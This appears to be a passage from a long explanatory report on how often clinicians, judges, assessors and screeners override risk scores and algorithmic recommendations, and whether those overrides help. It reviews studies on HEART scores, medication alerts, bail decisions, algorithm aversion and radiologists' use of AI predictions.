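Among patients with the same score, those whom the physicians admitted were generally more likely to have a bad outcome, so the physicians were using something beyond the score. To test whether they were only making better use of the nine facts than the score does, Alur and colleagues sorted patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees, given the nine facts and the score, could not separate patients further by risk. The physicians' decisions still tracked the outcomes within these groups. More complex models might have detected differences that the simple trees missed. Comparing only patients with identical facts would rule that out, but 2,893 of the patients fell into 669 such sets, most with only a handful of people.

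The physicians' decisions were nevertheless less accurate than a simple cutoff.

| Decision | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is 2 or more | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is 8 or more | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting only patients with a score of 8 or more is by far the most accurate policy in the table, but it misses 27% of the patients with a bad outcome, which few doctors would accept. The lower cutoff is more accurate than the physicians, but the choice between them is much closer than it looks from accuracy alone. In 1,000 such patients, the cutoff would avoid about 50 needless admissions and miss roughly four more bad outcomes than the physicians would, although rounding makes the second number very uncertain. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless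 admission, neither the cutoff nor the physicians have a clear advantage.

The physicians' judgment added the most in one of the seven groups. A policy that left only that group to them, and fixed the decision for everyone else, would have settled 86% of cases automatically. It would have cut the false positive rate from 77.0% to 53.6%, but also lowered sensitivity from 99.7% to 97.4%. The guideline minimum for sensitivity is 99%, so hospitals could not adopt this policy as it stands, but it shows how a doctor's judgment can add most of its value in a small share of patients.

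### Why better algorithms leave less room

Overrides can raise accuracy by at most the algorithm's error rate. If an algorithm is right 98% of the time, overrides can add no more than two percentage points, and a clinician can easily lose more than that by overriding correct recommendations. The table shows results for a hypothetical clinician who always overrides 40% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones.

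| Algorithm's accuracy | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 patients | Mistakes created per 1,000 patients | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 78.5% |
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84.0% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | 93.9% |

The clinician is equally skilled in every row, but the number of right recommendations that the clinician can spoil changes. If the algorithm's accuracy is *a*, overrides help only when the clinician is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. This threshold is 4 for an accuracy of 80%, 9 for 90% and 49 for 98%. The clinician in the table is 8 times as likely, which exceeds only the first of these thresholds.

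Real clinicians might override less as an algorithm improves, which would limit the damage. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on accurate systems and too little on poor ones. The errors that remain as an algorithm improves may also be of a different kind. An algorithm that makes better use of the recorded facts will still go wrong when the decisive fact is missing from the record, and a doctor at the bedside may spot some of those cases. Other errors are due to chance, and nobody can spot them in advance.

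### Why real overrides are hard to grade

To calculate *r* for real patients, researchers would have to know what would have happened if the clinician had followed the score, but hospital records show only what happened after the clinician's actual decision.

Some outcomes never enter the records. If two patients have the same mild heart attack and a doctor tests only one of them, the records will contain one heart attack, and a score that flagged both patients will appear to have raised a false alarm. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute coronary syndrome from ECGs, cites work by Corbin and colleagues showing that estimates of a model's accuracy can be very wrong when researchers include only patients with a recorded outcome.

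Treatment can also change the outcome itself, a problem that *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes from selective labels. If a clinician overrides a score upward and the resulting treatment prevents a heart attack, the override looks like a false alarm in the records, as with the warnings in the Chinese pregnancy check-ups. The better the treatment works, the more often this will happen.

Admission can create a bias in the opposite direction, because patients in the hospital get more tests and doctors act on the results. Kline and colleagues counted events over 30 days and, as in the Dutch HEART study, included procedures to open or bypass a coronary artery. An upward override can therefore lead to a procedure that counts as an event and makes the override look correct. Of the 601 patients with an event in Kline's validation group, at most 440 had a heart attack or died, so at least 161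 counted only because of a procedure. Procedures made up a larger share of the events among patients whose estimated risk was below 2%. Of the 28 patients in that group who had an event, three died and one had a heart attack. Some of the other 24 may have needed their procedure urgently, but doctors would probably have found no reason to perform one if they had sent the patient home without further tests.

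Suppose doctors admit 100 low-scoring patients, ten of whom would have had a heart attack at home, so ten of the overrides were right. Drugs prevent six of the heart attacks, and tests lead to procedures on eight other patients who would have been fine without them. Researchers who count only the heart attacks that still happen will conclude that four overrides were right. If they count procedures too, they will conclude that 12 were.

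A careful choice of outcome can reduce these problems. In the bleeding study, an emergency physician decided whether to admit the patient, but a specialist usually decided later whether the patient needed an urgent procedure. Alur and colleagues excluded purely diagnostic procedures and could see whether patients who had gone home came back.

### What random assignment and natural variation can recover

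Statistical adjustment is of limited help when outcomes are missing. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), when decision makers see things that the data lack, the records can only narrow the answer to a range. Researchers who want a single figure have to assume that patients with missing outcomes resemble patients with the same recorded facts whose outcomes are known. Broken-leg cases violate that assumption because the doctor treated those patients differently because of something not in the records.

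Random assignment avoids the assumption. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyzes trials that randomly assign whether the decision maker sees the algorithm's recommendation, and shows that they can reveal how the recommendation changes the number of mistakes even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose doctors in a hospital trial see 1,000 patients without a score and send home 600, of whom 12 have an event. They see another 1,000 with a score and send home 700, of whom 14 have an event. Nobody knows how many of the admitted patients would have had an event at home, but because patients were assigned at random, the total number who would have had an event if sent home should be about the same in both groups. The doctors missed two more of these patients with the score, so they admitted two fewer of them. They also admitted 100 fewer patients overall, so 98 of the avoided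 admissions would have been needless. Showing the score was worthwhile unless a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a needless admission.

The real-world experiment behind that paper involved judges and a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Following the score alone tended to give worse results than the judges' decisions, whether or not the judges had the score.

A trial of this kind measures the overall effect of showing the score, which combines the effect of overrides with that of cases where the score changed the doctor's mind. To test overrides directly, a hospital would have to randomly choose whether to follow the doctor or the score whenever they disagree. That would be hard to defend when the doctor believes the patient is in danger.

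Showing a doctor the score for only some patients can also distort a study's result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses an experiment in Wisconsin in which a single judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge might ignore the score to stay consistent, or start applying its patterns to the other cases, so the result may not predict what people would do if they saw the score every time. Researchers can check for this by giving different decision makers the score in different shares of their cases.

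When there is no trial, researchers can sometimes compare doctors or shifts instead. Suppose patients arrive at random times, and that cautious shifts admit 40% of them while relaxed shifts admit 30%. If 0.9% of all patients who arrive on a cautious shift die within a month, compared with 1.0% on a relaxed one, the cautious shifts prevent about one death per 100 extra admissions. Deaths are a useful measure here because they are recorded whether or not anyone ordered a test. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) used variation between shifts in this way to study testing for heart attacks.

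The result applies only to patients who would be admitted on some shifts but not others. It also assumes that cautious and relaxed shifts differ in nothing else that affects survival. This is a strong assumption for individual doctors, who, as Feng and colleagues stress, differ in how well they use information as well as in how cautious they are. If the cautious doctors are also better at treating the patients they admit, the comparison will overstate how many lives their extra admissions saved.

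## How often do clinicians override scores, and how often are they right?

Clinicians override anywhere from 6% of low HEART scores to 96% of medication alerts at some hospitals, but these rates alone don't show whether the overrides were right. Emergency physicians and primary-care providers seem to have added useful information to simple scores. However, reviewers have considered most overrides of some drug warnings to be mistakes, and in one American city nine out of ten judges did worse than the algorithm they were overriding.

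### Admitting patients with low HEART scores

In Wang and colleagues' study, emergency doctors entered the HEART scores themselves, so they knew when they were overriding one. They admitted 2,101 of 33,392 low-scoring patients. The table shows 30-day outcomes for the patients they admitted and those they did not.

| Event | Admitted (2,101) | Sent home (31,291) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 10 (0.48%) | 20 (0.06%) |
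| Heart attack | 1 (0.05%) | 11 (0.04%) |
| Stent or similar procedure | 24 (1.14%) | 43 (0.14%) |
| Bypass surgery | 5 (0.24%) | 6 (0.02%) |
| Any of these | 40 (1.90%) | 80 (0.26%) |

After adjustment for age, sex, race, hospital, total score, heart failure and kidney disease, the odds of an event were 5.16 times as high for the admitted patients. The doctors overrode only 6.3% of the scores, but the patients involved had a third of all the events, so the doctors were clearly not choosing at random. Still, just 1.9% of the admitted patients had an event. At that risk, admission is worthwhile on average only to someone who thinks a missed event is more than about 50 times as bad as a needless admission.

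The fivefold figure is less impressive than it looks because procedures make up about three-quarters of the gap, and heart attacks were equally rare in both groups. As in the study by Kline and colleagues, some of these procedures may have happened only because doctors admitted the patients. The rows add up exactly to the totals, which suggests that each patient appears only once. If so, the researchers may have counted a heart attack treated with a stent only as a procedure.

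Without the procedures, the rates are 0.52% and 0.10%. The ratio is still about five, but the rate for admitted patients is based on only 11 people, ten of whom died of causes the study could not establish. Heart failure and chronic kidney disease were both more than three times as common among the admitted patients, so some of the deaths may have been unrelated to the chest pain. Wang and colleagues had too few events to adjust this comparison. The admitted group exceeded the American guideline's 1% limit only if procedures are counted.

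Wang and colleagues could also have missed events among the patients who went home, because they searched only the records of their own health system and connected systems. The records would have to be missing more than 500 events in that group to close the whole gap, which is hard to believe. Closing the gap in deaths alone would take about 130 missing deaths, which is more plausible because a death at home may never reach a hospital's records.

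Much of what the doctors acted on was already in the chart. They admitted 19 of the 21 low-scoring patients whose troponin was at least three times the limit. The odds of admission were about 62 times as high for patients whose troponin rose or fell between tests as for patients with a single test. The HEART score used only the last troponin value, so doctors who looked at the trend had information the score left out. But a rule could use the trend too, and judging by its table, the model behind the fivefold figure did not adjust for it. Even for similar patients, the odds of an override at one hospital were a fifth of those at another.

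### Adjusting a commercial score in primary care

In 2018, primary-care clinics at Oregon Health & Science University asked their doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to check a risk score made by Epic and supplied with their records software. The score assigns patients to categories from 0 to 4 based on their estimated chance of visiting an emergency department or being hospitalized in the next year. Providers saw the category and could raise or lower it by one. They reviewed scores for 47,940 patients, leaving 85.7% unchanged, lowering 7.5% and raising 6.8%.

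The adjusted scores were better than the original ones at ranking patients by their risk of emergency visits, hospital admissions and death over the following year. At a threshold of 4, they also flagged more of the patients who had each outcome. At least one of these outcomes occurred in 32% of the patients whose scores providers had raised and 26% of those whose scores they had lowered. Providers could lower only scores that started above 0, so the patients whose scores they lowered were at higher risk to begin with. A fairer test of the downward overrides would compare these patients with others who started at the same score and kept it.

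The providers could add a lot of information because the Epic score uses only insurance, relationship status, whether the patient has a regular provider, recent hospital and emergency visits, and twelve diagnoses. In interviews, nine providers said they also considered how severe a disease was, how well patients managed their own care, and whether they had social support. Some also admitted to raising a score just to get a patient extra help, regardless of risk. If extra help worked, it would also make correct increases look wrong, so the study may understate how well the providers judged risk. The improvement was not statistically significant among Black patients, who made up only 3% of the group.

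### Testing too much and too little for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a machine-learning model of heart-attack risk from the records of 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They compared its predictions with the decisions of doctors who had never seen the model and so had no score to override. The doctors tested 2.9% of the patients, using either a stress test or cardiac catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the coronary arteries to look for a blockage.

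Many of the tests were of little use. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% went on to have a stent or bypass, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. The cost exceeded $150,000 per year of life saved for 62% of the tests, although testing as a whole looked like reasonable value at $89,714.

Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group. They might have had good reasons, because they could see each patient's ECG, which the model did not use. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. The researchers therefore looked at what happened to untested patients instead of relying on the model's predictions. Among those in the two highest of ten risk groups, 8.3% died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of heart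 damage within 30 days. That is about four times the 2% risk at which clinical rules call for considering a test.

Among high-risk patients who had neither a heart test nor an ECG, 4.3% had one of these events. Doctors who recognized the danger but thought a patient too frail for treatment would at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and painless, so they probably missed the danger in these patients.

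The shift comparison mentioned earlier provides more direct evidence. It uses the fact that some triage teams test more of their patients than others. For each patient, Mullainathan and Obermeyer calculated the testing rate among everyone else on the same shift. They then compared patients while controlling for predicted risk and for the hour, day of the week, week and year of arrival. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, race and income. Overall, those on high-testing shifts did no better. But in the highest-risk fifth of patients, the share who died within a year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of about a third.

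This effect is surprisingly large. The study's widest reported gap in testing for these patients is between 5.8% on the lowest-testing quarter of shifts and 32.3% on the highest. Even with that gap, the estimate implies about one death prevented for every ten extra tests. Chance may have inflated the estimate, or teams that test more may also be more alert to other dangers. Either problem would affect the estimated benefit of testing high-risk patients, but not the finding that doctors missed them, which doesn't depend on comparing shifts.

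Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that incentives alone cannot easily explain why doctors both over-test and under-test. Suppose a doctor judges risk correctly and tests every patient whose risk is above 2%. If the doctor earned money from each test, that threshold might fall to 0.5%. The doctor would then test many patients with a 1% risk, but would still test everyone with an 8% risk. Pressure to save money would raise the threshold, so the doctor might skip a patient at 3%, but would not test one at 1%. A doctor who tests the patient at 1% and skips the one at 8% must have misjudged which one is at higher risk.

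The argument assumes that the incentive is the same for every patient. If a hospital earned more from testing some patients than others, or if doctors thought some more likely to sue, incentives could produce both errors. But an incentive would have to favor testing low-risk patients over high-risk ones to explain the whole pattern, and there is no obvious reason it would.

Doctors who are paid to order fewer tests will drop the ones they think least useful, and the doctors in this study were often wrong about which those were. On shifts with less testing, doctors tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients instead of 3.0%, but they cut testing of the highest-risk patients almost as steeply. The same two errors appeared in insurance claims for 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients nationwide, although claims contain much less detail.

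### Medication alerts

The highest override rates come from software that checks each prescription against the patient's record and warns of problems such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. These warnings usually come from simple rules instead of a risk score, but the prescriber can see and dismiss them. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a commonly quoted range of override rates, 49% to 96%, from earlier work. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found a range of 46% to 96% across 23 studies. It also collected judgments by pharmacists, doctors and nurses on whether the overrides they reviewed were appropriate.

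| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Poor kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risks for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The share of interaction alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from none at one hospital to 95% at another, which is too wide to come from differences between prescribers alone. Part of the spread must come from the software and the reviewers, since each research team wrote its own criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but they might not have agreed with reviewers in other studies. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and Poly and colleagues list all five as finding more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

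In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) report one of the lowest rates of appropriate overrides. They studied 36 primary-care practices linked to two Boston teaching hospitals, where software warned prescribers about drugs that can be unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Over three years, prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts. The researchers checked 289 overrides against the patients' charts and judged only 29.4% appropriate. They accepted an override if, for example, kidney function had dipped only briefly or was borderline, or if the prescriber had already tried a substitute.

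The reason prescribers gave most often was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and the charts supported about a third of those overrides. Prescribers who were renewing a drug were right more often (36%) than those who were starting one (5%). The most frequent overriders were right only slightly less often than the others (28% compared with 32%), so a prescriber's override rate was a poor guide to the quality of the overrides. If the sample was typical, prescribers wrongly overrode more than half of all alerts, but it may not have been, because the researchers sampled only from prescribers with more than 20 alerts. They also judged the overrides by the charts and did not measure harm to patients.

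*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that only 28 of 382 reviewed alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. A prescriber who judged every such alert correctly would override about 93% of them. One who overrode only 60% of 1,000 such alerts would follow at least 327 irrelevant ones. The review concentrated on the 20 drugs whose alerts doctors overrode most often, so the hospital's other alerts were probably better. Still, the result shows why a hospital with a 90% override rate should check its alerts before blaming its prescribers.

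### Offender risk scores

Criminal-justice agencies score offenders' risk of reoffending and often let the assessor, who knows the score, change the risk level. Researchers can later check whether the original or the changed level better predicted new offenses.

When clinicians have changed a risk level, the new level has usually predicted reoffending less accurately than the original. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario* found that assessors in Ontario overrode 15.4% of risk levels and raised the level in 94.1% of those cases. The adjusted levels were generally worse predictors of reoffending. Parent (2022), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, a study of a score for young offenders, cites two earlier studies with the same result, including *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018), by Guay and Parent. In a study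 of the Static-99, a score for sexual offenders, clinicians adjusted 30 ratings, and the adjusted ratings were less accurate than the originals.

Upward overrides reduce accuracy when they move the wrong people. Suppose 100 medium-risk offenders have a 30% chance of reoffending and 100 high-risk offenders have a 50% chance. If an assessor moves 20 medium-risk offenders up without being able to tell who is more likely to reoffend, the high-risk group's rate falls to about 47% while the medium-risk group's stays at 30%, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 17.

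Some assessors may have raised a person's level because a new crime would be especially serious, even if it was unlikely. Such an override would lower measured accuracy even if the assessor judged the probability correctly. Closer supervision of people moved upward could also have prevented some new offenses, making those overrides look wrong. These possibilities don't make the adjusted levels better predictors, but they do make it harder to conclude that the assessors lacked skill.

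### Child-welfare screeners and a software fault

Screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were much better at spotting wrong scores. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate, and since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The highest-risk cases carry a flag, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. For a time, a software fault made the system read some of a family's records as zeros, so screeners saw scores that were too low or, less often, too high.

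*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw for 11,802 reports with the scores they should have seen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of the underestimated cases for investigation, but only about 30% of the others. They were apparently right to do so, since more than half of the underestimated cases that were investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. But the decision to offer services is also a human judgment, and the investigator may have reacted to the same facts as the screener.

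Screeners were less successful with wrong flags. They sent 57% of wrongly flagged cases for investigation, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, so they resisted the wrong flags somewhat more. But in a later version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared wrongly flagged cases with unflagged ones that had similar true scores, and screeners seemed more likely to send the flagged ones for investigation. There were only 41 such cases, too few for a firm conclusion. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged screeners from overriding.

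The screeners had heard the call and could open the same records that the software had misread, two advantages that a doctor may lack. It is easier to catch a mistake in a score's inputs than to predict better than a score with correct inputs. The nearest equivalent in a hospital would be a nurse who notices that the software has recorded a heart rate of 0 for a patient who is talking. Cases with underestimated scores were also riskier than other cases with the same correct score, so the screeners may have been responding partly to dangers that even the correct score would have missed.

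### Judges and pretrial scores

The most careful test of overrides comes from bail hearings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. The judges saw two risk scores and a recommendation. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

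A judge may override the algorithm out of leniency rather than disagreement about who is dangerous. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 128 of those released miss a court date or are arrested again. If only 109 of the 800 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, the algorithm chose better than the judge.

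Angelova and colleagues could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so they compared judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and lenient judges released nearly everyone with a low score. They used the trend from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone with a low score had been released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference probably came from how they used information outside the score. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money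 problems, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race.

This result does not hold for every court. In the experiment with a pretrial score described earlier, decisions based on the score alone tended to be worse than the judges' decisions. The comparison between bail judges and doctors is also uncertain. These judges were required by law to consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas a doctor has to weigh several outcomes and can order another test when in doubt.

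### Where overrides helped and where they hurt

Overrides can make scores more or less accurate, even when the override rate is low. Primary-care providers in Oregon changed about 14% of scores and made them more accurate, while assessors in Ontario changed about 15% and made them less accurate.

The more useful overrides seem to have come from people who knew specific, relevant facts that the score lacked. Emergency doctors could see troponin levels changing, primary-care providers knew how well their patients coped at home, and hotline screeners could read records the software had missed. But extra information was not enough for most of the bail judges, who gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address.

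The quality of the score also matters. The Epic score left out much of what providers knew. The pretrial scores were simple sums of points, but they predicted misconduct almost as well as a much more complex model, so judges had little to gain from interpreting the same file differently.

Some of the contrast may also come from the methods. The HEART and primary-care studies used outcomes that the overrides could change, and neither estimated what would have happened if clinicians had always followed the score. Angelova and colleagues did, and found that overrides caused harm. The HEART doctors might do well in such a test, because they overrode few scores and reacted to real warning signs, but nobody has yet compared them with a rule that uses the same signs.

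## Why do clinicians override scores even without an incentive to do so?

Clinicians would override some scores even if nobody paid them, judged them or sued them over it. People tend to lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and experts often overrate their own judgment. Even radiologists who considered an algorithm's predictions combined them badly with their own observations. Busy prescribers dismiss warnings out of habit. Some overrides also have sound clinical reasons. A study of incentives has to separate the effect of the incentive from these other causes, usually by comparing people who face it with similar people who don't.

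### Losing trust after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. They were visitors to a university laboratory or online workers, not clinicians. In the first experiment, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers. They used eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how the applicant had later ranked among classmates. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's rank from the same facts.

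Before the main task, one group of participants saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants next to the true results. A second group made their own predictions and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more applicants, at $1 for each prediction within five percentile points of the true result.

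People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them more on average ($1.78, against $1.38 for their own predictions). They also had less confidence in it. Those who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Seeing their own results did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves, even though they made larger mistakes than the model.

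Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. The same thing happened when people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative to the model was a stranger's predictions, so attachment to one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation. Unrealistic expectations may be part of it. In a task ranking the 50 American states by number of airline passengers, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 states exactly right, but it got 6 right.

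A doctor who expects that kind of accuracy from a risk score will soon be disappointed. In the Dutch study, about three-quarters of the patients HEART flagged at the usual threshold had no event. A doctor who admits flagged patients will therefore see many apparent mistakes, even though the score is working as intended.

Clinicians can also come to trust software more as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first but 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the software was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too blunt a measure to distinguish between these explanations.

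People may be more willing to use an algorithm if they can override it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people used imperfect algorithms more if they could modify the predictions even slightly.

### Experts who discount advice

People don't start out distrusting algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice:

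*weight on advice* = (*final estimate* − *first estimate*) / (*advice* − *first estimate*).

A doctor who first puts a patient's risk at 10%, sees a score of 2% and settles on 8% has given the score a weight of 0.25. In one experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph and then saw the same advice, which was off by only a pound. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. In another experiment, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own.

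These results are compatible with algorithm aversion, because the participants had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model perform also preferred it or were roughly indifferent.

Logg and colleagues gave 70 people who worked in American national security and 301 online workers the same advice on four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online workers gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online workers' when the advice came from an algorithm. This is weak evidence of how much accuracy experts lose in general, because the comparison covers only three events and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. The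 experts' reluctance to take any advice is better supported, and it suggests that a doctor who dismisses a score might have dismissed a colleague's advice too.

Overconfidence is probably one reason clinicians override scores. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes an earlier experiment in which people guessed which of three baseball players had won an award in each of 19 seasons. The researchers told them that always picking the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time. People who knew more about baseball followed this rule less, did worse and were more confident.

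That finding was only a correlation, so Sieck and Arkes tried to change people's confidence directly. Their participants, who included 114 psychology students in the first experiment, judged whether people favored physician-assisted suicide. They could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did. Telling them the right answer after each case did not reduce their overconfidence. More intensive feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy did, and they then relied on the equation more and made better judgments.

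Paying for accuracy would not necessarily make an overconfident doctor more accurate. Suppose a doctor is right 74% of the time but believes they are right 90% of the time, and a decision aid is right 87% of the time. The doctor will expect to earn more by overriding the aid, however large the bonus.

### Combining a prediction with one's own judgment

A doctor who trusts an algorithm still has to work out how much its prediction should change their mind. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, a revision of their 2023 working paper) studied this with 227 professional radiologists. They read chest X-rays from 324 past patients with the patient's clinical history, an algorithm's predictions, both or neither. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many of these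 conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the algorithm did not use, reduced their errors by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information of their own, and correctly combining it with the algorithm's predictions would have been more accurate than using either alone.

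The correct combination follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to state in odds:

*final odds* = *own odds* × *likelihood ratio*.

Among patients who look the same to the radiologist, the likelihood ratio is how often the algorithm makes a particular prediction when the condition is present, divided by how often it does so when the condition is absent. Suppose the radiologist puts the chance of the condition at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 makes them even, so the radiologist should now put the chance at 50%.

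The radiologists departed from this rule in two ways. First, they gave the algorithm too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the radiologists in effect raised the likelihood ratio to the power 0.26 and their own odds to the power 0.88. Under the rule, both powers would be 1. In the example, a radiologist using these weights would move from 20% to only about 30%.

This mistake wastes information but can't by itself make anyone worse off, since the radiologist still moves in the right direction. The radiologists' second mistake, which can do harm, was treating the algorithm's prediction as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray they had just read.

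For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and estimates a 60% chance of disease, and the algorithm predicts 30%. Because 30% is higher than the usual 10%, a radiologist who forgets about the overlap will treat it as further evidence of disease and raise the estimate, to about 67% with the weights above. But if the algorithm usually predicts a much higher chance for X-rays with a similar shadow, 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. The radiologists' answers showed this pattern. When the algorithm's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

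The algorithm improved radiologists' accuracy when it gave a condition a very low probability and reduced it when the prediction was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that hospitals should usually divide cases between radiologists and the algorithm instead of showing radiologists its predictions. The algorithm would decide the cases where its confidence was high. For one type of abnormality, if missing it was serious enough, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases and decide most of those without seeing the prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should see the prediction in many more cases.

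This recommendation depends on the errors being hard to correct. The radiologists saw 50 examples of the algorithm's output beforehand but lacked long experience with it, unlike those in the blood-clot study. The algorithm also dates from 2019, and a more accurate one would probably leave fewer cases for radiologists to decide alone.

### Rules that doctors know but don't use

Some doctors don't consult a rule even when they know it. In 2001, Graham and colleagues published a survey of American emergency physicians about the Ottawa Ankle Rule, a short checklist for deciding whether an injured ankle may be broken and needs an X-ray. Sieck and Arkes report that 96% of the physicians knew the rule, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time. Doctors in one emergency room used an aid for diagnosing reduced blood flow to the heart even less. Its developers first required the doctors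 to use it, and when they made it optional, the doctors used it for 2.8% of patients.

Both figures are old, and newer records suggest that clinicians now use some rules more routinely. In Wang and colleagues' study, clinicians documented a HEART score in at least 41% of chest-pain visits with a troponin test, although their hospitals tracked completion, which may have encouraged them.

Sieck and Arkes discuss several possible reasons why people don't use decision aids. An aid may demand extra work or an unfamiliar way of thinking. Some professionals feel that making the judgment is their job and that leaving it to an equation would be a dereliction of duty. Others remember when their unorthodox decisions succeeded and forget when they failed.

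The benefit of an aid is also hard to see in a single case. If an aid is right 87% of the time and a doctor 74%, the doctor may still wonder whether today's patient is one of those the aid gets wrong. But when the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, the aid is more likely to be right. Out of 100 patients, the aid is wrong on 13 and the doctor on 26. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 39 patients, and the aid is right on 26 of those, or two-thirds. If they sometimes make the same mistake, the aid's share is even larger. Without a specific reason to think this patient is different, the doctor should side with the aid.

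### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see too many warnings start ignoring them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Singh and colleagues cite research identifying workload and repeated exposure as causes, and other work showing that screen design affects how often clinicians override.

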